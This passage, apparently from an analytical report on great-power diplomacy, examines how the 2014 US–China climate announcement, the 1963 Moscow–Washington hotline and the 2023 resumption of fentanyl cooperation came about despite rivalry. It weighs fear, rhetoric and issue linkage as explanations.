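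Relations on climate improved in 2013. John Kerry, the new secretary of state, set up a joint working group on subjects such as clean vehicles and electricity grids, and Obama and Xi agreed to limit hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful warming gases used in air conditioners. In January 2014 Kerry asked Stern what they should do next. Someone on Stern's team proposed that the two presidents jointly announce their targets for the 2015 Paris climate conference a year early, during Obama's November visit to Beijing. Stern liked the idea but doubted that China, which saw itself as a leader of the developing countries, would want to "walk down the aisle" with the United States.

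Goodell's *How a deal was sealed* describes the months that followed, drawing on interviews with Stern and John Podesta, Obama's climate adviser. Stern called Xie in February, and Kerry raised the idea with Xi a few days later. The Chinese were interested but not eager. In March Obama sent Xi a private letter that covered North Korea and the South China Sea as well as climate, and he brought up the proposal again when they met in The Hague. Xi was noncommittal, according to officials quoted by The Irrawaddy. In the summer the Chinese told Podesta and Stern that a deal might be possible, but not until 2015.

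Obama wrote to Xi again in early September, sending a two-page letter about what the presidents could announce in Beijing. Later that month Vice-Premier Zhang Gaoli met Obama in New York and told him that Xi had decided to go ahead.

In the last week of October, the Chinese made their first numerical offer, which was to stop their carbon dioxide emissions from rising by 2030. The Americans wanted an earlier date, but the Communist Party's Standing Committee, China's highest political body, had already approved 2030. Podesta and Stern worried that critics at home would say China had a licence to pollute for 16 years. They knew that China had an internal goal of getting 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2030, and they asked Beijing to publish it. The Chinese hesitated. They also wanted wording, which the Americans disliked, about the different obligations of rich and poor countries.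 The two sides settled both points the day before the summit.

### Security language without an enemy

American defence officials were already describing climate change as a security problem before the announcement. Four months earlier, Chiu (2014), in *The National Security Implications of Climate Change*, told a Senate subcommittee on behalf of the Pentagon that climate change could weaken fragile governments and open the way to extremism. In October, the Department of Defense's *2014 Climate Change Adaptation Roadmap* (2014) said it posed "immediate risks" to national security and called it a "threat multiplier", meaning it makes other dangers worse. Both documents attributed the danger to floods, droughts and rising seas. Chiu also quoted the latest defence review, which said climate change created "both a need and an opportunity for nations to work together".

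So security language can coexist with an agreement when the threat is not the other party. That fits the view that threat narratives hinder agreement when they describe a race rather than a shared risk. But American politicians had long used China as a reason to do nothing about climate change. In 1997 the Senate passed a resolution against any agreement that left out developing countries, and Stern says that China was always the one that worried Congress most. Portraying China as a free rider was milder than portraying it as an enemy, but it was still an obstacle to a deal.

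Race framing was also common in clean energy. In a November 2010 speech, Energy Secretary Steven Chu called China's success in the field a new "Sputnik Moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957 (Department of Energy, *Secretary Chu*). He spoke of a global race for the jobs of the future and quoted Obama's promise not to "play for second place". The US government also acted on this rivalry, putting duties on Chinese solar products in 2012. In July 2014, while the secret climate talks were under way, it added more (Danko, 2014, *U.S.-China Solar Fight Lurches Forward*). Five weeks after the climate announcement, it confirmed duties of up to 165% (Fortune, 2014, *Solar flares*).

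The two governments reached an agreement despite generally poor relations. Fortune's *U.S., China put on rare show of unity over carbon emissions* (2014) noted that cyber-espionage and regional security had dominated relations for a year. Many Chinese also believed that Washington wanted to contain their country, and the two governments were in a trade dispute over equipment that would help them keep the agreement.

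A defender of the blocking claim can answer that Chu's race was about jobs and exports. Nobody thought the country with the best solar panels would dominate the world for good, so losing was tolerable and a limit on emissions did not look like surrender. This reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim to say that only belief in a final victory blocks agreements, and that talk of competition with China is harmless in itself.

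Copenhagen is a bigger problem for the claim. In 2009 the Obama administration was already calling climate change a grave common danger, Stern had already offered Xie his "positive pillar", and nobody was presenting emissions as a contest that America had to win. The framing was much the same in 2014, yet the 2009 talks nearly collapsed and the 2014 talks led to a joint announcement. The comparison isn't perfect, because Copenhagen involved almost every country in the world. Still, the disputes over binding targets and outside review were largely between Washington and Beijing, and a shared fear of climate change did not settle them.

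### What changed after 2009

Air pollution gave Beijing its own reason to burn less coal. Goodell cites a study that linked dirty air to 1.2 million early deaths in China in 2010, and the American ambassador told him that the Chinese government would face "a social revolt" if it did nothing. In February 2014, the two governments' *U.S.-China Joint Statement on Climate Change* described climate change and air pollution as "twin challenges". Three days after the November announcement, in an interview with Hu titled *Clearing the Air With a Sino-U.S. Climate Pact*, Xie cited Xi's view that China should cut emissions to meet its own needs, not because others demanded it. A government has good reason to say this after negotiating with a rival, whether or not it is true, but China did have a smog problem and policies to reduce it.

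Obama had also found a way to act without Congress. A climate bill failed in the Senate in 2010, and for several years he had little to offer another country. In June 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed the Clean Power Plan, which would use existing law to cut emissions from power stations to 30% below their 2005 level by 2030. Goodell reports that this gave the negotiators leverage because they could show that the United States was serious about cutting emissions. Stern (2020) likewise writes that Obama's visible action at home "translated directly into international leverage". The announcement did not need a vote in the Senate, where a treaty would have failed.

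The form of climate agreements had also changed. Kyoto negotiators bargained over targets that countries then had to meet. By 2014 governments were moving to a system in which each would choose its own target, announce it and let others review its progress. The Foreign Service Journal (2017) calls this "pledge and review" and credits Stern's team at the State Department with developing it. Forest Trends' *How The Warsaw Climate Talks Spawned The New China-US Climate Deal* (2014) dates the decisive step to a UN meeting in Warsaw in 2013, when the word "contributions" replaced "commitments". It argues that most commentators were wrong to think the Beijing announcement had fundamentally changed the negotiations.

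Parallel pledges avoided two of the hardest problems at Copenhagen. Neither president had to accept a target set by the other, which mattered in Beijing, where an emissions limit set abroad could look like a foreign limit on growth. Neither country made its pledge conditional on inspecting the other. In the joint announcement, which has no penalties or verification procedure, each country states only what it "intends" to do. The two sides did negotiate over the targets, because neither leader wanted to be associated with an embarrassing offer, but each country remained responsible for its own.

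The bad state of relations may even have helped. *Getting past “You go first”*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, gives as one cause that both governments saw climate as a fairly uncontroversial subject on which to improve a frosty relationship. China was also hosting a summit and wanted something big to announce. If this account is right, rivalry can help motivate an agreement as well as prevent one.

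Secrecy helped too. The talks lasted nine months and nothing leaked, though many people knew about them. American conservatives attacked the deal, which the columnist Charles Krauthammer called the most one-sided since the sale of Manhattan, but the presidents had already announced it. Political backlash against proposing a deal with a rival matters less when two leaders can make it privately and without a vote.

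Fearon's method of removing one cause at a time suggests which of these mattered most. Without the Clean Power Plan, the Americans would have had no credible target to offer. Without the smog and the plans to burn less coal, Beijing would have had much less to pledge. If the negotiators had insisted on binding targets and inspections, they would probably have repeated the argument they had at Copenhagen in 2009. The deal could also plausibly have failed if Obama had presented emissions cuts as a way to defeat China, since that would have confirmed what many in Beijing already suspected. The absence of race framing on emissions may therefore have been necessary, though it had not been enough at Copenhagen.

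### How much the targets asked

The targets sound demanding. *Bob Perciasepe’s statement on US-China climate announcement* (2014), made on behalf of an American climate think tank, said they would need "major undertakings by both countries". But *U.S. and China Sign Symbolic Emissions Plan*, a Reuters report by Spetalnick and Martina, called the plan "largely symbolic". Under the test that Downs and his co-authors proposed, the depth of each target depends on how far it went beyond what the country would have done anyway.

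| | What it announced | What it had already planned |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Emissions 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025 | About 17% below by 2020, with new rules for power stations and trucks on the way |
| China: emissions | Carbon dioxide to peak around 2030, earlier if possible | Economic reforms and measures against air pollution that Washington expected to bring a peak before 2030 |
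| China: energy | About 20% of energy from non-fossil sources by 2030 | The same figure, as an internal goal |

The US target added roughly four to six percentage points to the cut in emissions that the existing trend would have produced by 2025. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* on the announcement, the target would raise the average fall in emissions from 1.2% a year between 2005 and 2020 to between 2.3% and 2.8% a year between 2020 and 2025. If emissions had reached 17% below the 2005 level in 2020 and then kept falling at 1.2% a year, they would have been about 22% below it in 2025 (83 × 0.988⁵ ≈ 78% of the 2005 level), compared with the target of 26% to 28%.

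Even that probably overstates what the agreement added. The White House said the cuts were achievable under existing law, and Obama had proposed the most important rules months before China agreed to anything. Every country also had to offer a target for Paris by early 2015. But Stern calls the American number "quite a stretchy target" and recalls a debate inside the government about going beyond what looked feasible. China's participation may have strengthened the case for a higher figure, but it is hard to say by how much.

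China's energy target required 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of new nuclear, wind, solar and other clean capacity, more than the capacity of all its coal-fired power stations at the time. That enormous effort doesn't show how much the agreement changed China's plans, because China already had the goal and the Americans persuaded it to publish it. The peak date had also gone through the Standing Committee before the Americans saw it, and the White House expected China to beat it. The White House was promoting the deal and had reason to make the promise look safe, but its forecast also implies that the promise required little extra from China.

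Publishing the announcement still had some value. Xie told Hu that emissions targets would go into China's five-year plans, where they would be legally binding, and he hoped to use them to push economic reforms. Officials who wanted cleaner energy could now cite their president's public promise. The announcement committed China to little and the United States to only somewhat more, although its promises were far more specific than the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons.

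Judging the announcement by its depth also misses its effect on other countries. The United States and China produced over a third of the world's emissions, and their quarrel had given others an excuse to wait. Jairam Ramesh, who had negotiated for India, told Goodell that Obama and Xi had "broke[n] the logjam". In September 2015 the presidents issued the *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015), which described climate change as a new pillar of the two countries' relationship, much as Stern had hoped in 2009. The Paris Agreement followed in December and was built on national pledges of the same kind. Stern says that he and Xie were still arguing two days before the Paris talks ended, but that both knew by then that they had to finish.

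### Paris and after

The pledges were easy to abandon because they depended on domestic politics. The Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan in February 2016, and it never took effect. In June 2017 Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. He complained that it allowed China to build coal plants that America could not, but he also rejected the case for climate policy in general, so he would have had reason to leave whatever China did. Rivalry with China or a rejection of the policy itself could also explain why the AI dialogue ended in 2025.

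Joe Biden brought the United States back into the Paris Agreement in 2021. Stern had warned before the election that cooperation with China "won't get off the ground" without the right mix of competition and collaboration, because members of both American parties were by then alarmed by Beijing's conduct in Hong Kong, Xinjiang and the South China Sea. Talks restarted, but China suspended them in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, along with several other kinds of cooperation, including work against illegal drugs. This was issue linkage, making cooperation on one subject depend on concessions or good relations on another. Nobody had changed how they talked about the climate, and calmer language about emissions would not have protected the talks, because China stopped them out of anger over Taiwan.

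The two governments resumed the talks after Biden and Xi met in Bali that November. A year later, in the same week as the Woodside summit, they issued the Sunnylands statement, named after the Californian estate where their envoys had met. Both governments backed tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030 and revived a joint working group, and China agreed that its next targets would cover all greenhouse gases, not just carbon dioxide. By 2024 Podesta was America's climate envoy, and he told the Associated Press about cooking risotto for his Chinese counterpart, Liu Zhenmin. As in 2014, the cooperation went on alongside American suspicion of China. *US Hostility Toward China Threatens Global Climate Progress* (2024), an opinion article in Common Dreams, complained that Washington treated China's lead in green industries as a security threat.

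On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the Paris Agreement for a second time. By June 2026, other governments were preparing for that year's UN climate conference without the United States. China's environment minister told them that the process would not stop or slow down because of "the absence of individual countries", according to AsiaOne's *Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out, China says* (2026).

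By 2026, relations between the two presidents were much warmer than in 2014, but climate cooperation had not returned. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). Two months later, Xi agreed with Trump and Vladimir Putin to increase the production of oil products, according to *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (Carbon Brief, 2026).

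## Why did the United States and the Soviet Union agree on a hotline at the height of their rivalry?

On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct telegraph line between Washington and Moscow, soon known as the hotline, so that their leaders could reach each other in an emergency. In the 2014 climate talks between the United States and China, the danger came from emissions, and neither country was the other's declared enemy. In 1963 the American and Soviet governments publicly accused each other of trying to impose their systems on the world, and each had nuclear weapons that could destroy the other's cities. They still agreed on a way to avoid war, which suggests that describing a rival as a threat does not necessarily prevent agreement with that rival.

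### Proposals that went nowhere

*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the idea of a hotline to 1958, about five years before the agreement. That year the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied nuclear bargaining, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of Parade magazine, suggested it to American officials. In 1960 Gorkin proposed it to Nikita Khrushchev and John F. Kennedy, and both expressed interest. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, recommended proposing a telephone line at the Vienna summit of June 1961, but nobody raised it there.

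American intelligence analysts had doubts about a hotline, but the CIA's *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961), a draft memorandum written two months before the Vienna summit, describes two good uses for one. If American warning systems detected signs of a possible attack, the president could tell Khrushchev that he was putting bombers in the air as a precaution. Both sides could then go on alert instead of being tempted to strike first. A leader could also warn the other about a stray missile, and would probably be believed, because a country starting a war would not fire a single weapon and announce it.

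But the analysts thought reassurance would often be worthless, because a government planning a surprise attack would also promise peaceful intentions. In a crisis, each side also tries to keep the other guessing about how far it will go. The analysts wrote that there was "a premium on bluffing", and that a handy line might lead one leader to demand answers the other didn't want to give. Khrushchev, for example, might call every time an American reconnaissance plane flew near the Soviet Union. Allies were a problem too. West Germany's Konrad Adenauer and France's Charles de Gaulle would dislike Washington and Moscow settling matters between themselves, and the Chinese would be even more suspicious.

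The proposal then got stuck in the disarmament talks in Geneva. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*, the United States included "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in a draft disarmament treaty in April 1962. On 16 July the Soviet Union added improved communications to its own draft, but would not separate them from its programme for general and complete disarmament. This issue linkage tied a measure both governments wanted, at least on paper, to a much harder bargain.

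A week after the Soviet amendment, a reporter asked Kennedy whether he was making progress on an emergency telephone line to Khrushchev. He replied that he had not done that, and added, "I think the problem is not at the present time communications" (*The President's News Conference*, 1962). He thought the two governments understood each other but disagreed. Three months before the Cuban missile crisis, he did not seem to think the matter urgent, although presidents have reasons to play down unfinished business at a news conference, and his own government had proposed better communications in April.

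### Slow messages during the missile crisis

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. On 26 October Khrushchev sent him a long private letter suggesting a way to end the crisis. Soviet ships would carry no more weapons to Cuba, and the United States would promise not to invade, after which Soviet military specialists would no longer need to be there.

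The State Department's copy, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), records when it arrived. A messenger delivered the letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 in the afternoon, and the embassy had to translate it and telegraph the text. The telegram reached the White House at 9:15 in the evening. If that was Washington time, seven hours behind Moscow, the letter took about eleven and a half hours to get from the embassy's door to the president. (In 1963 Time magazine put the slowest exchanges of the crisis at seven hours.)

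Khrushchev used both kinds of security language in this letter, describing the rival as a threat and also the situation that both leaders were in. He called the blockade piracy and accused Washington of threatening war. He also described the two governments as pulling on a rope in which they had tied "the knot of war", which would tighten the more they pulled.

More letters followed, some contradicting each other, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess at Moscow's intentions. When Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles, he had the message broadcast on the radio. In the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), Kennedy said he was answering the broadcast before the official text had reached him. He added that events had been approaching a point where they "could have become unmanageable".

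On 12 December 1962 the United States submitted a working paper, "Reduction of the Risk of War Through Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication", to the Geneva conference. It proposed a direct line among other measures, and offered to adopt them together or separately. Miller (2020) records in *Nuclear Hotlines* that the Soviet Union accepted the line on 5 April 1963, to Washington's surprise.

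### What the two governments signed

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), in the Federation of American Scientists' copy, is only three paragraphs long. The line was "for use in time of emergency". Each government had to keep its own end working and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. Most of the detail was in a technical annex:

- A telegraph cable ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio circuit through Tangier served as a reserve, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021).
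- Messages from Moscow went out in Russian and messages from Washington in English, so each side translated what it received.
- Each government gave the other four sets of teleprinters for its own alphabet, with a year's supply of spare parts.
- The United States also supplied encoding machines for Moscow, and the Soviet Union paid for them.
- Each government prepared the coding tapes for the messages it would send and delivered them through the embassies. Neither had to reveal the codes it used elsewhere.

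The hotline carried written messages, not calls on a red telephone. The original idea was a voice line, but officials worried about mistranslations, awkward phrasing and leaders losing their tempers. A written message gave the recipient time to think and consult advisers.

The hotline agreement limited no weapons, and the *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow* (1963) called it "a limited but practical step". But it created a link that neither government could have built alone. It also avoided the problem of verification, which held up much of the rest of arms control. Americans were still arguing about whether a ban on nuclear tests would need inspectors on Soviet soil. The hotline needed no inspectors, because either side could check that it worked by sending a message, and neither would gain by secretly breaking it.

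### Fear or softer language?

Historians can explain the timing in two ways. Fear of a shared catastrophe may have driven both governments to agree, whatever they said about each other. Or the Cuban missile crisis may have led them to tone down their rhetoric, and the better atmosphere made agreement possible. The second explanation fits better with the claim that threat narratives block agreements, because it implies that the deal depended on softer language.

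The case for softer language usually rests on Kennedy's *American University Commencement* speech, which he gave in Washington on 10 June 1963. The Council on Foreign Relations, for example, describes the speech and then notes that negotiators agreed on the hotline ten days later. In the speech, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude towards the Soviet Union. He praised Russian achievements, recalled that at least 20 million Soviet people had died in the Second World War, and warned against seeing "communication as nothing more than an exchange of threats".

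Kennedy's speech came too late to be the reason for the hotline. The Soviet Union had accepted the idea more than two months earlier, and the two delegations had begun working on it directly on 9 April, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *U.S. Cool To U.K. "Hot Line" Interest*. Kennedy mentioned "the proposed arrangement for a direct line" in the speech. At most, the speech could have helped the negotiators finish.

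Even the most conciliatory speech of Kennedy's presidency contained threat language. He called communism "profoundly repugnant" and said that the Communist drive to impose a system on other countries was the main cause of world tension.

A better version of this explanation is that the softening began in private, before the speech. Kennedy had written warmly to Khrushchev at the end of the crisis about making progress on disarmament. The magazine editor Norman Cousins also carried messages between the two men and urged Kennedy to give the speech. But according to American University's account, Cousins came back from a meeting with Khrushchev in April 1963 and reported that the Soviet leader was frustrated with Kennedy's tepid response so far. Moscow accepted the hotline that same month, so Khrushchev apparently did not think the Americans had softened much when it did.

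The speech more plausibly helped the treaty on nuclear testing. According to a State Department *Editorial Note* on the speech, Khrushchev called it the best by any president since Roosevelt. He said so on 26 July, the day after negotiators initialled the treaty. But the treaty banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, not underground, where they were hardest to detect. Despite both fear and a friendlier tone, the two sides had still not settled their dispute over inspections.

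The documents fit the fear explanation better. The title of the December working paper lists ways a war could start by mistake. Kennedy's government began to press for a separate agreement less than five months after he told reporters that communications were not the problem, and the obvious event in between was the missile crisis. American officials also attributed the Soviet acceptance to the crisis, according to the memoirs of Mason Willrich (cited by Miller), who drafted the American negotiators' instructions. But this is an American explanation of a Soviet decision, and it could be wrong even if the officials were confident in it, as Americans had been about why Khrushchev put the missiles in Cuba.

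Fear alone doesn't explain the agreement, however. The two governments came close to a confrontation over Berlin in the summer of 1961, but that only renewed the State Department's interest in a hotline. The Cuban missile crisis was different because it exposed a specific problem, slow messages, that a fairly cheap device could fix. Washington had also stopped treating the hotline as part of a disarmament treaty. That change may have mattered as much as fear did, although the crisis probably caused it.

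Fearon's method of removing one cause at a time suggests fairly clearly that the crisis mattered more than the speech. Without the speech, the two governments would very probably have signed anyway, since they had already agreed in principle. Without the crisis, the hotline might have remained a proposal in the rival disarmament drafts for years. But both leaders had shown interest since 1960, so the two governments might still have agreed eventually, and the crisis may have hastened the agreement rather than made it possible.

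The hotline therefore counts against the blocking claim's assumption that leaders who describe a rival as a threat become unwilling to make agreements with it. Simon and Simon write that one purpose of the line was to let leaders discuss their differences away from the public and the need to produce inflammatory Cold War rhetoric. By their account, the line could be useful even if the rhetoric continued. But the two leaders had just lived through the danger they were trying to reduce, and the measure they agreed on required them to give up almost nothing. Hostile language could still have blocked agreements that required larger concessions.

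### The Six-Day War and the 1971 upgrade

The hotline opened on 30 August 1963, but neither leader used it for anything important for almost four years. In May 1967 Egypt expelled United Nations peacekeepers from the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. War in the Middle East looked likely, with the Soviet Union backing the Arab states and the United States backing Israel. According to Simon and Simon, neither leader used the hotline from 12 May to 4 June. The two governments communicated through ambassadors and ordinary letters, and the Soviet Union rejected American proposals to act together.

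Israel attacked on 5 June. At 7:59 that morning, Washington received the line's first substantive message, from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, according to another State Department *Editorial Note*. He wanted Washington to restrain Israel. The archival notes to the *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (1967) show how much faster communication had become since 1962. Lyndon Johnson approved his reply at 8:47, American operators sent it at 8:57, and Soviet operators received it at 8:59.

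The two sides exchanged 20 messages in six days. The line's clearest success came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. Washington used the line to explain its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean, so that Moscow would not mistake them for intervention in the war. In 1961, the CIA's analysts had thought a line could serve a similar purpose.

Two days later, as Israel advanced in Syria, Kosygin warned over the hotline that unless the fighting stopped within hours, Soviet military action could bring the two powers "into a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". In response, Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The crisis passed, partly because Israel had by then taken the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Miller concludes that the hotline made matters worse at that moment. He also notes that Henry Kissinger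 used it to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow during the India–Pakistan war of 1971.

A fast line doesn't make governments decide quickly, either. The notes in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* mention an eight-hour gap between two messages in one exchange. Simon and Simon argue that speed caused a different problem, because leaders busy with the hotline could miss information arriving through slower diplomatic channels. They think the hotline was a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis.

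Both governments still valued the hotline enough to improve it. On 30 September 1971, during the first talks on limiting nuclear weapons, they agreed to add two satellite circuits, one American and one Soviet, because cables and radio stations were vulnerable. The same day, they signed an agreement on nuclear accidents that specified some of the situations in which they would use the line. The satellites came into service only in January 1978. Relations had thawed by 1971, so the upgrade supports the softening explanation better than the original agreement does. But the two governments kept the line running when relations worsened again, and in 1984, a tense year, they agreed to add fax machines.

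Schelling wrote in 1984 that he and others had seen the hotline as a first step, but that it had not led to many other measures for calming crises. Washington and Moscow did not open permanent centres for exchanging military notifications until later that decade.

### Lines to Beijing

The United States and China copied the idea, with worse results. In March 1971, an American official planning the opening to China suggested a hotline and predicted that the Chinese "could easily accept this proposal" without attaching political conditions. Miller, who quotes the memorandum, notes that the hotline took nearly three decades. The two governments signed an agreement on a line between their leaders in April 1998, shortly after China set up a similar one with Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*.

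The first serious test came a year later, in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. The United States said the bombing was a mistake. President Bill Clinton tried to call Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take the call for several days.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed without permission on the island of Hainan, where China detained its 24 crew members for 11 days. In the first hours American diplomats and commanders called their Chinese contacts on ordinary phone lines, but nobody answered. The two militaries had no dedicated line of their own, and Americans then regularly cited the incident as a reason to create one.

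China's defence ministry resisted a hotline with the United States for years. The two countries' defence ministers agreed to one in November 2007, and their officials signed the arrangement for a Defence Telephone Link in early 2008. In 2015 the two militaries added rules for using the link in a crisis. When American fighters shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina on 4 February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart the same day. Beijing refused, and its defence ministry later said this was because the Americans had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

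Chinese officials have given American counterparts a fairly consistent reason for distrusting crisis lines. China wants American ships and aircraft to stop patrolling close to its coast, and a crisis line might encourage more patrols by making them safer. Chinese officials have compared it to giving a seat belt to someone who drives too fast. They would prefer the driver to slow down, or at least to keep worrying about a crash. The CIA used part of the same reasoning in 1961 when it noted that governments in a crisis like to keep their opponents guessing.

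China's political system also makes it hard to answer quickly, because nobody can speak for the country until the Communist Party leadership has settled its position. Refusing a call can be a useful protest as well. In its statement about the balloon, the defence ministry treated conversation as something the other side has to earn by behaving well, whereas the Americans wanted a line that would work when relations were bad.

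On paper, the United States and China are nearly as well prepared for a crisis as Washington and Moscow were, but their agreements to install lines don't commit either side to answering them. The lines still have some use, since officials have held scheduled calls on the defence link, and a leader who urgently wants to talk has a way to do so. Moscow also did not use its hotline in the weeks before the Six-Day War, when it might have helped to prevent the fighting. The difference is that Kosygin used it on the first morning of the war, when he feared being drawn in. China has not yet faced a crisis with the United States as frightening as the Cuban missile crisis, and nobody can be sure that its leaders would stay silent in one.

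American threat narratives don't easily explain the unanswered calls. When Jiang declined to speak to Clinton in 1999, Washington officially described its goal as a "constructive strategic partnership" with China, and nobody was talking about an AI race. Harsher language in later years may have made Beijing less willing to talk, but Beijing was already leaving calls unanswered before then.

Military contacts resumed after the Woodside summit, and in September 2024 the American commander in the Pacific spoke by video to the head of China's Southern Theatre Command, which covers the South China Sea. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he and his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, had agreed to set up military channels "to deconflict and deescalate" problems, 27 years after the leaders' line and 17 after the defence link. The two governments negotiated again over crisis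 communications in 2026, with AI incidents also on the agenda.

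## How did cooperation on fentanyl resume in 2023?

The two governments resumed cooperation against fentanyl, along with military contacts, at Woodside in November 2023. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid about 50 times as strong as heroin. Fentanyl and similar drugs contributed to 72,776 deaths in the United States in 2023, according to Liu (2026), *China’s Role in America’s Fentanyl Crisis*. Chinese companies had first supplied the drug itself, and later many of the precursor chemicals that Mexican cartels use to make it. American politicians often blamed Beijing for the deaths, sometimes in harsher words than they use about AI. Beijing still agreed to help in 2023 and 2025, each time in exchange for something specific.

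### How cooperation broke down

Until 2019 China controlled fentanyl-type drugs one compound at a time, so a chemist could alter the molecule slightly and sell a version that was still legal. Xi promised Trump a broader ban in December 2018, at the dinner in Buenos Aires where they also agreed a truce in their trade war. China announced the ban on 1 April 2019, and it took effect on 1 May. *Announcement to place all fentanyl-related substances under national control* (UNODC, the UN drugs office, 2019) lists the changes to the fentanyl molecule that bring a substance under the ban, such as swapping one group of atoms for another of the same type. *China to regulate all fentanyl drugs as controlled substance* (McNeil and Kinetz, 2019) reported that American officials had long wanted a broader ban.

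After the ban, the trade moved from finished fentanyl to precursors, many of which have legitimate industrial uses. Chinese producers had adapted similarly before, switching to three other precursors when China placed controls on two in 2017, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

In 2020 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese police ministry's Institute of Forensic Science on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply with American goods. The department announced the listing on 22 May and it took effect on 5 June (Baker McKenzie). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2020) linked the institute to the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. But the institute includes China's National Narcotics Laboratory, so the United States was now sanctioning part of the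 system it wanted help from. *Narcotics body urges compliance after sanctions lifted* (Yang, 2023), in the state-owned China Daily, said the listing had brought anti-drug cooperation to a low point.

China suspended drug cooperation with the United States on 5 August 2022 in response to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists the suspension as one of eight countermeasures, which also included stopping the climate talks and cancelling three sets of military talks.

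Beijing withdrew its help on fentanyl after Pelosi's trip because Washington wanted that help, although the trip had no connection with the drug. In this kind of bargaining, called issue linkage, a government stops cooperating on a subject where the other side needs it more, and can then ask for something in return for starting again. Fentanyl suits this purpose better than climate does, because China needed to reduce its own smog regardless of who visited Taiwan, while the people dying of fentanyl were mostly in North America. Chinese experts describe this imbalance openly. Zhang Li of the People's Public Security University says the United States has a very strong need for Chinese cooperation on drugs, according to *禁毒合作写入成果共识，中美还可以做更多事* (2026), a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television.

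Cooperation may have broken down before China formally suspended it in 2022. According to a White House fact sheet (2023), China resumed reporting suspicious shipments to an international database at the start of November 2023, after a gap of nearly three years. The reports must therefore have stopped around the end of 2020, after the sanctions on the institute and well before Pelosi's trip. That timing fits Beijing's complaint about the sanctions, though the pandemic and generally bad relations could also explain why the reports stopped.

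### What each side gave at Woodside

Beijing made its main grievance public in April 2023, seven months before the summit. Wang Wenbin, a foreign ministry spokesman, complained that American sanctions on the forensic institute and the narcotics laboratory were damaging cooperation (CGTN, 2023). He also objected to sanctions on Chinese companies and to Americans blaming China. He claimed that China had helped as much as possible, which the American state broadcaster VOA called misleading because Beijing tied its help to the wider relationship.

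Washington continued to pressure China. On 3 October, six weeks before the summit, the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese network that it called a "source of supply" for American traffickers and Mexican criminal groups, according to Seow (2023). The same day, the Justice Department announced eight indictments of Chinese chemical companies and their employees.

The exchange took about two weeks. China restarted its incident reports at the start of November. On 15 November the presidents agreed to set up a working group on drugs. The next day the Commerce Department took the institute off the Entity List, and China's narcotics commission issued a notice warning companies about the laws on drugs and precursors. By then Chinese authorities had also begun to act against some suppliers, and some companies had closed, according to the White House.

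The official text of the delisting, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Removal* (2023), mentions a review but no bargain. State Department spokesman Matthew Miller was more open. According to Ching (2023), in *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation*, he said the listing had been "a barrier to achieving cooperation" and that removing it was appropriate given what China was willing to do.

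Neither side changed its language much. According to the White House, Biden told Xi at the summit that their countries were in competition and raised human rights abuses in Xinjiang. The next day, his government lifted a sanction it had imposed over those abuses. The Chinese notice to companies warned of American "long-arm jurisdiction" and entrapment by foreign police, according to Yang.

The concession drew political criticism in Washington. Inside U.S. Trade's *Republicans decry trade of entity list removal for China’s help on fentanyl* describes objections from several members of a House subcommittee. Rayhan Asat, a Uyghur human rights lawyer, told VOA that fentanyl was a grave concern but so was what she called the ongoing genocide of her people. Removing an organisation from the Entity List is also harder than adding one, because the committee of government departments that runs the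 list can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Still, the administration did not need Congress, so its critics couldn't stop the deal.

Drug cooperation depended on both the general state of relations and a particular concession. Climate talks resumed after the Bali meeting of November 2022, but drug cooperation took another year and required the delisting, so better relations were apparently not enough to restart it. They probably still helped, since it is hard to imagine Washington lifting the sanction, or Beijing resuming cooperation in return, in the months after Pelosi's visit.

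### The working group and the chemicals

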